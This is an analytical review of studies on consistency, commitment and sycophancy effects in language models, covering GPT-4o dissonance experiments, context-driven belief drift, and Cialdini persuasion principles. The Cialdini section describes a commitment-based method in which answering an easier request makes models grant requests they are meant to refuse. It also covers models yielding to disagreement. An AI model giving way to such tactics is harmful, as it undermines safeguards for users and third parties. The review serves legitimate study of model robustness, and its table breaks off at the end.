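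Before the researchers added the question, the gap between ratings of Xi after favourable and hostile essays was 2.35 points with choice and 2.18 without. Afterwards, the gaps were 1.95 and 1.03. Unexpectedly, reminding GPT-4o that it had chosen to write the essay does not seem to have made the essay more influential, while reminding it that it had been under orders roughly halved the essay's influence. The samples were small and came from different days, and the researchers also changed the rating instructions slightly. Even so, the difference could come from GPT-4o discounting an essay it was ordered to write, rather than from commitment to an essay it chose. The main experiment cannot separate these possibilities because it had no group asked to write an essay without any mention of choice or compulsion.

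### From choice to selfhood

The argument for selfhood has three premises:

1. Offering a choice makes GPT-4o's ratings move further towards the essay.
2. The tone of the text in the context window cannot explain this, because a favourable essay is equally favourable whether or not the model chose to write it.
3. Only something that serves the model as a self could make its own choice matter.

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has developed an analogue of selfhood, meaning that it behaves as if it had a point of reference for sorting information into what is its own and what is not. They don't mean that it has consciousness or free will.

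The 900 conversations support the premise that choice makes a difference, at least for GPT-4o in late 2024 and with this pair of prompts.

The essay's tone may be the same in both groups, but the text in the context window differs. It includes "freely choose" in one group and "I insist" in the other, and either phrase can change how GPT-4o uses the essay later. A person reading the transcript would also treat the essays differently, because an essay the assistant apparently volunteered is stronger evidence of what it thinks than one written on a user's orders. A model that has learned to continue conversations plausibly could give the volunteered essay more weight simply by predicting what such an assistant would say next.

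Another pair of pilots shows that a small change in wording can greatly alter the effect. In both, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate Putin based on its broad knowledge of him, but in the second they also told it not to base its ratings on the essay. Choice widened the gap by 0.26 standard units in the first pilot and by 0.87 in the second. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the extra instruction stopped the model from trying to please a user who had demanded a favourable essay, and so revealed its "true" attitude. It is at least as likely that GPT-4o discounted the essay more when it had been ordered both to write it and to ignore it, since both orders implied that the essay did not express its own view.

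The last pilot fits even less well with the idea that GPT-4o has a self. The researchers ran it through OpenAI's API and denied GPT-4o a choice in two ways, either ordering it to write a particular essay or saying it had been randomly assigned to do so. The gap in stated opinion between favourable and hostile essays was 1.25 standard units after an order, 1.64 after random assignment and 2.15 after an offer of choice. If the effect depended only on whether GPT-4o had a choice, the two groups without one should have had similar gaps. Instead, their gaps differed by 0.39, over 40% of the difference between the order and choice groups. With at most 20 conversations in each group, the 0.39 difference might be due to chance.

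In another branch of the same pilot, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether it had chosen its essay. It often said it had not, even when they had offered it a choice. This was a reasonable answer, since they had steered it towards one essay. Offering a choice widened the gap by 0.94 in this branch and by 0.91 in the branch without the question, so the wording of the prompt kept its effect even though the model often denied having chosen. In a study of people, researchers would usually take such a denial as a sign that the manipulation had failed.

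The premise that only a self could make choice matter would need evidence against these other explanations. Lehr and colleagues argue that if an agent's choice alters the effect, then logically the agent must exist, at least as a point of reference. But a program with two rules could show a larger shift under choice without having a self. It would raise Putin's rating by 0.8 if the conversation contained a favourable essay, and by a further 0.3 if it also contained the words "freely choose". GPT-4o is far more complicated than that, so it may well represent the assistant in the conversation as a character who did or did not choose something, as a novelist does with characters in a book. If an analogue of selfhood means only this kind of representation, the conclusion is reasonable but modest, because the self-image that Aronson's and Steele's theories require is much more than that.

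Theories of human consistency don't make the inference any safer. Lehr and colleagues write that all the major theories rely on a sense of self, but Festinger's original version of dissonance theory and self-persuasion don't require one. Even in people, a larger change of opinion after a free choice would not show which of these processes caused it.

### Essays supplied by the user

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object to the premise about tone on more general grounds. They point out that the context window cannot be a rival hypothesis, because every effect of a prompt, including the effect of choice, comes about through it. Models are also known to respond strongly to small and arbitrary changes in a prompt, and Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that the wording about choice is different.

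This shows that the selfhood argument has not ruled out the alternatives, but it does not explain why choice had the effect it did. If GPT-4o had something like a self, that self would also operate on the text in the context window, so both sides can accept that the effect comes from the context.

Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first Putin study three times. In each, either GPT-4o wrote the essay, as before, or the user supplied a finished one in a message. They ran one version on the ChatGPT website and another through the API. In the third, they put the whole exchange into a single block of text, with tags marking which parts came from the user and which from the model. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay in all three versions, whoever had written it.

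The basic shift therefore does not require GPT-4o to have written anything. This seriously weakens the case that the first study demonstrated dissonance, since someone who only reads an essay has done nothing that could conflict with their opinions. However, the shift after a user's essay might have a different cause. A user who pastes in praise of Putin may seem to admire him, and sycophancy would then raise GPT-4o's rating of him.

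Cummins and colleagues did not test the effect of choice. They repeated the first Putin study, which offered the model a choice in every conversation, and varied the essay's author and direction. Their results account for the kind of shift that also appears when the model is ordered to write the essay. They don't address the additional 0.56 that appears with a choice, on which the whole case for selfhood rests.

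They also go too far in arguing that a model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, since the role labels are part of what it reads. *Beyond Sycophancy* reports that GPT-4o was much more likely to adopt a planted moral view when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier answer than when it presented it as the user's view. The Putin experiments show that authorship is unnecessary for a shift, but they don't show that it can never matter.

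In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they treated a machine as human. They say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance and explicitly denied that the results indicate sentience. They also present new data that, in their view, invalidate the evidence in Cummins et al.'s letter. A difference between the effects of the model's own essays and a user's would show that authorship affects GPT-4o's stated opinions, but would not by itself show that the effect of choice depends on a self.

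A researcher could test for self-reference by giving GPT-4o the same prefilled essay every time and varying whether it is told that the writer had a choice and whether it is told that the writer was GPT-4o or another assistant. If "another assistant freely chose to write this" increased the shift in GPT-4o's stated opinion as much as "you freely chose to write this", choice would be acting as information about how seriously to take an essay. If choice mattered only when the essay was attributed to GPT-4o, the case for some kind of self-reference would be much stronger than it is now.

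### Matching the textbook instead of people

Whether the model's behavior in the experiment is human-like also depends on what people do. Lehr and colleagues treated it as established that people change their attitudes more, or only, after a free choice. The 39-laboratory replication found no such difference. Compared with the neutral-essay group, students' opinions shifted about 94% as far when they had little choice as when they chose freely.

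The corresponding figure for GPT-4o is about 76%, but it should be close to zero on the traditional account. GPT-4o's large shift under orders is therefore closer to the students' results than to the traditional account, although its additional shift when given a choice is closer to the traditional account.

One explanation is that GPT-4o learned the textbook account from its training data, including a claim about people that may be wrong. It could reproduce the effect without recognising the experiment. In stories and everyday conversation, people also treat a willing statement as more sincere than a forced one, and a model could learn the distinction from such text.

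The mismatch might simply reflect how strongly each experiment restricted choice. The students in the low-choice group still felt fairly free to refuse, and a university experiment could not easily insist as bluntly as the researchers did with GPT-4o. People under real orders might discount their essays too. Even so, until researchers can reliably show that choice has this effect in people, finding it in a model cannot support the claim that people and models respond to the same conditions.

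### Opinions that shift without an essay

According to Dolan, Lehr said it was an open question whether other models would behave like GPT-4o. Researchers testing newer models have mostly studied the broader question of whether a model's stated opinions change as text builds up in its context window. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their opinions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again.

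In the debates, two models took opposite sides and tried to convince each other. In the persuasion test, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind. These tests covered moral dilemmas and requests that one model would accept and another would refuse on safety grounds. In the reading test, the models read up to 80,000 words of political or historical writing and answered survey questions on topics like gun control and abortion. In the research test, they searched for material on the same topics themselves and took notes.

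Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving the models tasks in which their choice of tool or action implied an opinion. For instance, someone who supports veganism might be expected to pick a vegan restaurant. The table gives the percentage of stated opinions that changed, then the percentage of behaviours that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
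| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

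Some answers would change at random if a model were simply asked twice. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated opinions after doing research, so randomness can explain little of the 13.5% it changed after reading. Randomness could explain more of the changes on the debate questions, because the researchers chose safety requests on which models disagreed, and a model's answers may vary more on those.

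The reading results matter most for the dispute about dissonance, because models' stated opinions moved after they had only read a book, without defending a position, choosing a side or writing anything that could conflict with their opinions. The shift was usually towards the politics of what they had read. Doing research moved stated opinions less, probably because the research agents kept only short excerpts and summaries of what they found.

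Geng and colleagues tested which parts of the books caused the changes by hiding the sentences most closely related to each survey question. On a selection of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases with the full text, and in 83% to 90% of cases with 10 to 200 relevant sentences hidden. DeepSeek V3.1 changed its answers much less even with the full text, and hiding sentences had no consistent effect on it. At least for Grok 4, the general slant of a long text seems to have mattered more than its arguments on the particular issue. This is close to the simple carry-over of tone that Lehr had expected to find in GPT-4o.

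The debates come closer to induced compliance, because each model had to argue for a position. If arguing for a side made a model more committed to it, the model should change its opinion less often in a debate than when another model simply tries to persuade it. GPT-5 did change less often in debate, as did Claude 4 Sonnet, but only barely. GPT-OSS-120B changed equally often in both tests, and DeepSeek V3.1 changed more often in debate. The tests were not designed for this comparison, but they show no sign that arguing for a position generally makes models more committed to it.

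*Beyond Sycophancy* provides a comparison for the size of the Putin effect. In one of its 2026 experiments, eight models including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a moral dilemma on a seven-point scale. They then saw their earlier answer together with an argument for a different one. When the argued position was within two points of their own, the models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it. At four points or more, they moved only 7% to 24% of the way. GPT-4o's essays about Putin stood about 2.7 points from its usual rating, and it moved 27% of the way towards them when given a choice about writing them and 18% when ordered to. The topics and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the essays appear to have influenced GPT-4o about as much as an ordinary argument in the context would.

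The effect of distance largely disappeared when four of the models answered factual questions. Qwen-3.7-Max did not move towards the wrong answers at all. There were only 17 factual questions, so this is weak evidence about facts in general. Still, results about Putin or moral dilemmas may not apply to an agent that is diagnosing a software fault and can check its opinion against a test.

Other work applies terms from human attitude change to models that face disagreement from someone else. Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, describes a model such as Qwen3.5-9B as experiencing a form of cognitive dissonance when it meets information that contradicts a position it has stated. This use of the term is wider than the one Festinger's followers would apply to an essay experiment, where the conflict comes from the person's own act. Lerman varied the authority of the source and the quality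 of the evidence across 12 health claims. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) studied agents whose peers disagreed with them. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents switched at a pressure level above 70%, while GPT-4o-mini agents switched at 40% to 50%, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

For agents, Geng and colleagues' findings on behaviour are the more worrying part of this evidence. Stated opinions changed mostly in the first few rounds of persuasion, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. After debating, Claude 4 Sonnet changed about 25% of its stated opinions but 40% of its actions. Asking an agent whether it still holds its original view would therefore miss some of the change in its behaviour.

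## Small agreements that lead to larger ones

A fundraiser who wants a large donation may begin by asking for a signature. The psychologist Robert Cialdini explains such tactics by a principle he calls commitment and consistency. People tend to stay consistent with what they have already decided or done, so a first commitment makes the next one easier to get. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) lists this among Cialdini's six principles of influence, alongside reciprocity, scarcity, liking, authority and social proof.

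Dissonance theory predicts that people will change their opinions after they act, while Cialdini's principle predicts that they will agree to a later request, which they can do without changing their minds. A man who has signed a petition might put up a poster for the same cause because refusing would look odd, even though he cares about it no more than before.

Cialdini thinks a commitment is more likely to affect someone's self-image if it is active, public, effortful and freely chosen, according to Conversion's guide for web marketers. Experiments give some support to free choice and public agreement, but pooled studies have found that the difficulty of the first request makes little difference.

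### The soap survey and the billboard

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser gave the foot-in-the-door technique its name in 1966. In their first experiment they telephoned housewives and asked each to let a group of men into her home to list and classify her household products. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), which adapts the experiment for language models, gives the results for the 156 women:

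| Contact three days earlier | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Answered a few questions about household soaps | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer questions, but never had to | 33.3% |
| Became familiar with the caller, with no request | 27.8% |
| None | 22.2% |

Knowing the caller made little difference. Promising to answer the questions made only slightly more, although the commitment principle suggests that a promise should have a larger effect. However, the percentages fit groups of 36, in which 19 women agreed after answering the questions and 12 after only promising to. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the experiment is weak evidence that promising to answer has less effect than answering.

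In their second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to allow a large billboard about careful driving in their front yards. Only 16.7% agreed when this was the first request. Other residents had received one of four small requests two weeks earlier: to display a small sign or sign a petition, either about safe driving or about keeping California beautiful. Of those asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76% later agreed to the billboard. About 47% or 48% agreed in each of the other three groups, including the people asked to sign the petition about California's beauty, a request unrelated to driving or signs. A different person made the second request and behaved as if he had no connection with the first, so the residents were not just doing another favour for someone they knew.

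### Raising the price after the agreement

Car dealers are said to use a related tactic, the low-ball. A customer agrees on a price, and the salesperson then claims to have discovered that the car must cost $500 more. Many customers still buy it, including some who would have refused the higher price at the start. The low-ball worsens the terms of an agreement before the person has acted on it, whereas foot-in-the-door adds a second request after the person has granted the first.

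Cialdini and three colleagues tested the low-ball tactic in three experiments in 1978. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) reports their results. Compliance was 52.9% with the tactic and 24.1% without it in the first experiment, 60% and 20% in the second, which had only ten people in each group, and 60.4% and 31.3% in the third. Cialdini's team also found that the tactic worked only when people had been free to turn down the original offer.

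### How large the effects are

The 1984 meta-analysis *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* estimated the foot-in-the-door effect at r = 0.17 and called it small even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agreed to the larger request, that correlation would mean about 58% agreed after a small first request and 42% without one. The correlation was about 0.32 for the soap survey and about 0.59 for the small safe-driving sign. The meta-analysis also found that the technique needs a prosocial topic, such as a charity or road safety, which limits what the technique can explain about sales.

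*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication of the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. A small act can even have the opposite effect. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* contrasts the commitment account with the possibility that people who have worn a ribbon in support of blood donation will feel they have done their part and be less willing to volunteer.

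The low-ball has a somewhat better record. Burger and Caputo combined 19 published studies and found that 53.7% of people complied after a low-ball, compared with 32.6% without one, an odds ratio of 2.41. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* covers 23 studies with 4,733 people and gives a similar odds ratio of 2.47. The true effect could be smaller if studies that found no effect went unpublished.

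The low-ball seems to work better when the increase is small. When researchers in one study asked people for $2 for a cancer charity, 26.3% gave it. When they first asked for $1.50 and then for another 50 cents, 40.5% gave the full $2. When they first asked for 50 cents and then for another $1.50, only 10.8% did. Burger and Caputo found four more comparisons in which the cost rose by at least half. Across all five, the low-ball did slightly worse than making the full request at the start. People may resent a large increase as a trick, or they may judge what is reasonable by the first price.

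### Why people agree again

Freedman and Fraser thought that people who help without being pressed come to see themselves as the kind of person who helps. This self-perception account implies that payment should weaken the effect, because it gives people another reason for having helped. In 1979 Miron Zuckerman and colleagues asked people to take part in a five-minute telephone discussion, and two days later asked for a 25-minute interview. Among people offered no payment for the discussion, 64.3% agreed to the interview, compared with 33.3% of those offered $1.50 and 45% of those who had received no earlier call.

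Donald Gorassini and James Olson (1995) tested the self-perception explanation more directly, and their results counted against it. They had people rate their own altruism between the two requests. Granting the first request raised both self-rated altruism and later compliance, but people who had come to see themselves as more altruistic were no more likely to grant the second request. It's also hard to see why one small favour should shape someone's self-image for two weeks, when they will have granted and refused many other requests in the meantime.

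Another explanation is that people want to look consistent to others. In two low-ball studies, the requester interrupted some participants before they could say yes to the first offer. These participants accepted the worse terms less often than those who had agreed aloud. Someone who has said nothing cannot look insincere by backing out. But Burger and Caputo point out that a spoken promise may also strengthen a person's commitment to the action itself, or their sense of obligation to the requester.

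Some evidence suggests that the low-ball effect depends partly on a sense of obligation to the requester. Jerry Burger and Richard Petty found in 1981 that the effect shrank or disappeared when someone else announced the less favourable terms. It grew when participants had no chance to carry out the original favour, perhaps because they felt they still owed it. Such an obligation can't explain the billboard experiment, in which a stranger made the larger request. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) tested foot-in-the-door with the second request made immediately or two days later, by the same person or someone new. The technique raised compliance in three of the four combinations, so it needs neither a delay nor a familiar requester. Low-balling and foot-in-the-door probably have partly different causes.

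People also differ in how much they value consistency. In 1995 Cialdini, Trost and Newsom measured this with a questionnaire and later telephoned the same people to ask for help with a 50-question survey. Among people with a strong preference for consistency, 66% agreed after first answering three short questions and 50% agreed without them. Among people with a weak preference, the figures were 68% and 71%. This fits Cialdini's principle, but a difference of 16 points would occur by chance about one time in ten. The strong-preference group was also no more likely than the weak-preference group to agree after the short questions. It differed in being less willing to do the survey when the short questions didn't come first.

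Nancy Eisenberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1987) gave children coupons for toys and asked them to donate one to poor children. A day or two later, the children could either play or sort coloured paper for children in hospital. Having donated made ten- and eleven-year-olds more willing to sort paper but made no difference to five- and six-year-olds. The researchers had expected this, because children under seven do not yet use their past behaviour to predict what they will do next. The result suggests that the human effect depends on seeing oneself as someone who behaves consistently, although younger and older children differ in many other ways.

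### Seven principles tested on language models

Cialdini has since helped test his principles on language models, including a seventh, unity, which is a sense of shared identity. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) held 28,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, making two kinds of request that it is meant to refuse. The model complied with 33.3% of control prompts and 72.0% of prompts that used one of the principles. When it had first granted a smaller request, its compliance with the milder kind rose from 19% to 100%.

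The larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *PNAS*, May 2026), tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before replying, on six requests that the models are meant to refuse. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, request, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. They used a pilot study to choose requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes granted, so the compliance rates leave plenty of room to detect a change but don't show how often these models fail in ordinary use. Another language model graded the replies as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades correlated fairly well with those of two human raters (about 0.73).

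Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% overall. The averages for each principle were:

| Principle | Control | With the principle | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Every principle raised compliance in every model, and the rise was statistically significant in 19 of the 21 combinations. Commitment accounts for about a third of the total rise, and without it the average rise would be around 12 points. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, presents the drop in the overall effect since 2025 as a sign that newer models are harder to sway. They may well be, but the older study also included an easier request, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

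Meincke and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the principles, because the size of each effect depends heavily on how they worded the principle. The control column supports this warning. All seven controls used the same six requests and the same three models, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. Differences in wording that were meant to be neutral produced this 38-point spread, which is larger than the effect of commitment.

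The comparison for commitment is also less closely matched than the others. For authority, the control and test prompts described almost the same scene and differed in who was asking. For commitment, the control was only the request, while the test prompt added an earlier exchange in which the model answered an easier, related question. The 36-point rise therefore combines any effect of commitment with any other effects of that exchange.

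### A commitment or a worked example

Language models readily continue patterns in their context. Programmers use this by putting a few sample questions and answers into a prompt, which is often enough to show a model how to handle the next question. The commitment prompt has the same form. When the second request arrives, the context already contains a similar question and a full answer under the assistant's label, so another full answer is a natural continuation. The control has no such example to counteract the model's training to refuse. Compliance could therefore rise even if the model kept no track of having committed itself to anything.

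An earlier question with an acceptable purpose may also make a related request look like part of the same study or project, and an assistant that sees an earlier answer may infer that its instructions allow the subject. None of these explanations makes the result harmless, because answering an easier request does not make it acceptable to answer one that the model should refuse.

Researchers can separate the explanations without using dangerous requests. Suppose a developer tells an assistant to keep its replies under 100 words. A user first asks for 120 words and gets them, then asks for 400. The experimenter can change what comes before the second request and see whether the assistant breaks the limit:

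| Before the larger request | If commitment matters | If the worked example matters | If the context's meaning matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant grants the smaller exception | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| The same exchange, credited to another assistant | Little or no rise | Rise | Rise |
| The assistant promises a small exception but has not yet made one | Rise | Little or no rise | Some rise |
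| The assistant does an unrelated favour | Perhaps a small rise | Little or no rise | Little or no rise |
| The user pastes in a 120-word reply | No rise | Some rise | Some rise |

Meincke and colleagues accidentally came close to making the last of these comparisons. In their reciprocity prompts, both control and test, the user supplied material resembling the answer to an easier, related request. Compliance was 24% with the control prompts and 31% with the test prompts, well below the 47% for the bare request in the commitment control. Related material in the context was evidently not enough to make the models more compliant. The comparison is loose because the wording differed in other ways, but it suggests that something about the assistant's own answer matters. Either commitment or the worked example could explain that.

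*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on door-in-the-face, which reverses the order of foot-in-the-door. Someone first makes a request large enough to be refused, then retreats to a smaller one. The study compared compliance with the smaller request when it followed the refused larger one, when it came alone, when it followed an unrelated request that the model had refused, and when it followed a harmless question that the model had answered. The harmless question is a version of the unrelated favour, and answering it first lowered compliance in all nine models.

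This result differs from the billboard experiment, in which people first asked to sign an unrelated petition were nearly three times as likely to agree as people with no earlier request. If models had a general tendency to keep saying yes, the harmless question should have made them more likely to comply. It may instead have made the next request stand out as unusual. Freedman and Fraser's two requests also both supported public-spirited causes, so they had more in common than a harmless question has with a request that a model is meant to refuse.

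Simple versions of both explanations predict that a model will keep refusing after it has refused once, whether to stay consistent or because it copies its last reply. But in the same study, refusing a large request made some of the nine models more likely to agree to a smaller one than when the smaller request came alone. It made others less likely to agree. For the models that became more likely to agree, the smaller request may have looked reasonable beside the larger one, and that contrast could have outweighed the example of a refusal.

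The closest tests of what happens when an exchange is credited to another assistant use other tasks. *Beyond Sycophancy* varies the stated author of a planted answer, but the answers are moral judgements, so the experiment cannot show whether the stated author affects a model's decision to grant a request.

*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) gives some support to the worked example. It describes agents that continue a task over several sessions, with one model taking over another's history partway through. After the swap, the second model's performance shifted toward the first model's, and the shift was larger when there was a larger gap between the two models' performance working from their own histories. The correlation between gap and shift was 0.93, and 0.91 among runs in which the earlier sessions had the same pattern of right and wrong outcomes. When Qwen3.5-27B inherited the history of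 the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the amount of verification it did fell nearly to the smaller model's level.

Qwen3.5-27B had done none of the inherited work, so it could not have formed its habits by doing that work. The record of the work was enough to influence them. But a model may read an inherited history as its own, so the earlier work may still appear to be its own even after the swap. *New Model, Old Habits* also cautions that the changes in habits do not prove what caused the changes in performance.

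The most revealing of the missing comparisons is one in which the model agrees to a small request but doesn't carry it out, because the agreement gives the model something to be consistent with and almost nothing to copy. Freedman and Fraser had such a group, the women who agreed to answer questions about soap but never had to. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* uses all four of their groups with models, and the same harmless requests. However, the models in that design play the part of people, so results that match the human ones would show that the models can predict how a housewife acts after making a promise, but not that they feel bound by promises they make themselves.

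*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) comes somewhat closer. Partway through a question-answering task, some agents received a prompt to commit, some received neutral filler of the same length, and ordinary agents received neither. The agents' behaviour varied less with the commitment prompt than with the filler, but the difference between the commitment prompt and no added text did not hold up after correction for multiple comparisons. A measure of similarity between the agents' internal states rose from 0.922 to 0.979 with the filler alone and to 0.995 with the commitment prompt, so much of the apparent commitment on that measure came from sharing the same text. Settling on an answer also differs from promising a user a favour.

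Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on models. They think the most plausible reason is that human text is full of people keeping their commitments, and that human feedback then rewards models for being cooperative. They also think the effect probably lies deeper than explicit reasoning, since it survived when the models reasoned before replying. That does not follow, because the reasoning models also had the earlier exchange in context, and a model's explicit reasoning could have included the argument that, having answered the first question, it might as well answer the second.

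## Holding to an answer because it is one's own

When a model agrees to a small request and then a larger one, it is hard to tell whether the model is keeping to a commitment or copying an example. Answers to factual questions are easier to study because a researcher can hide the first answer, replace it with a wrong one or attribute it to another model, and can calculate how much new evidence should change the answer.

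Choice-supportive bias is people's tendency to think better of an option, or become more confident in it, because they chose it. Much of the research concerns memory. According to the review *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, people often remember features as belonging to the wrong option, mostly by crediting the one they chose with good features it lacked. Someone who rented the smaller of two flats may later misremember it as having the better kitchen.

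A choice can also distort the next judgement. In 2007 Jazayeri and Movshon had people watch a field of moving dots, make a two-way choice about their direction and then estimate the exact direction. The estimates were strongly biased towards the earlier choice. One explanation is that people stop keeping track of the alternatives once they have chosen, which saves effort and keeps their later actions consistent.

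Other tendencies can look much the same. Suppose a man guesses that a town lies at 25 degrees north and sticks to this after a friend says 17. If the cause is anchoring, 25 would have influenced him whoever had mentioned it. If he is copying, he is repeating what he wrote down without reconsidering the question. If it is confirmation bias, he is giving his friend's opinion less weight because it disagrees with his. If it is choice-supportive bias, he trusts 25 more because he chose it.

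### An answer shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tried to separate these causes in language models. The team, from Google DeepMind, Google Research and University College London, worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 12B. A typical question asked whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. Each trial had four steps:

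1. The model chose an option. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answer letters, adjusted to match how often it was right.
2. They gave the model the question again, followed either by its earlier answer or by "xx" in place of the answer.
3. They told it what another language model had answered and how accurate that adviser was, from 50% to 100%. The adviser agreed, disagreed or had its own answer replaced by "xx". It did not really exist.
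4. The model gave a final answer.

The researchers put each of 2,000 questions to Gemma in all 36 combinations of these conditions.

Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they would remember their first answer, and even asking how sure they were could affect their final choice. If the researchers leave a model's first answer out of the context window, the model has to answer from scratch.

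Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% with the first answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden.

When the adviser's answer was also "xx", Gemma learned nothing new. It never changed an answer it could see, but the averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time. Those changes came from random variation and small differences in the prompt, so preventing them by showing the answer does no harm. It is more worrying that seeing its answer made Gemma about 0.21 more confident in it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

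This increase has no good justification. Gemma had the same question and knowledge as before and had written out no reasoning the first time, so its earlier answer was not new evidence. The case is less clear for OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers. It changed its answer in 18.1% of trials when its earlier answer was visible and in 42.6% when it was hidden. The visible answer may stand in for reasoning that the model can no longer read, so some reluctance to abandon it would be sensible.

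### Copying, context and ownership

To test whether Gemma was just copying, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly. In some trials they replaced its answer with the wrong number. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was not repeating whatever it saw. But it might still copy on questions it can't answer as reliably, such as a town's latitude.

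Another possible explanation is that models give more weight to text in the context window than to what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the earlier answer were in the context. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when its earlier answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. This gap of 16 percentage points was close to the 19 in the main experiment, so a general preference for text in the context can explain little of the effect.

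In the most important control, the researchers tested the effect of ownership by telling Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which was not a significant difference. This counts against anchoring, since an anchor should work whoever supplied it. The essays about Putin had a different result, moving GPT-4o's ratings whether the model or the user had written them.

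However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, because the new message also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while the original didn't mention the accuracy of Gemma's own answers. Both messages gave the adviser's accuracy, which is a reason to rely more on the adviser than on a model of unknown accuracy. Adding the same remark about accuracy to both versions would show how much of the change came from ownership.

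### How far disagreement should move a model

Bayes' rule gives the correct response to the adviser. Suppose the model is 75% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. If the model's answer is right, the adviser must be wrong, which has a probability of 0.30. If the model's answer is wrong, the adviser must be right, which has a probability of 0.70. The model's new confidence should be:

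(0.75 × 0.30) ÷ (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.225 ÷ 0.400 ≈ 0.56

The model should become much less sure but keep its answer. With two options, it should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

When its answer was hidden, Gemma overreacted to opposing advice, changing its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount under Bayes' rule. In the example, its confidence in its first answer would fall by 0.48 instead of 0.19, to just 27%. Agreeing advice changed its confidence by only 1.1 times the correct amount.

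Gemma switched its answer too readily when an adviser disagreed. If the adviser had 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96. The three thresholds should have been 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the difference between opposing and agreeing advice as a special sensitivity to contradiction. That may be partly right, but when Gemma's answer was hidden, the context contained no earlier answer for the adviser to contradict. Over-trusting the adviser would also produce some of the difference. If the model treated every 70% accurate adviser as 90% accurate, disagreement would move its confidence from 0.75 to 0.25, 2.7 times as far as it should. Agreement would move it to 0.96, only 1.7 times as far as it should,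 because confidence has less room to rise than to fall. Gemma's actual ratio for agreement was below 1.7, so over-trust is probably not the whole explanation.

### Stubbornness and over-yielding together

Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence. After allowing for that boost, the researchers found that opposing advice still moved its confidence about twice as far as it should have. In the example, the advice would lower confidence by about 0.38 and the visible answer would raise it by 0.21, giving 0.58, close to the correct 0.56. These are averages applied to a single case, but they show how a model can reach a reasonable level of confidence through two large errors that nearly cancel.

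Other models combined the errors in different proportions:

| Model | Switched under opposing advice, answer hidden | Switched under opposing advice, answer visible | Effect of opposing advice compared with Bayes' rule (answer hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
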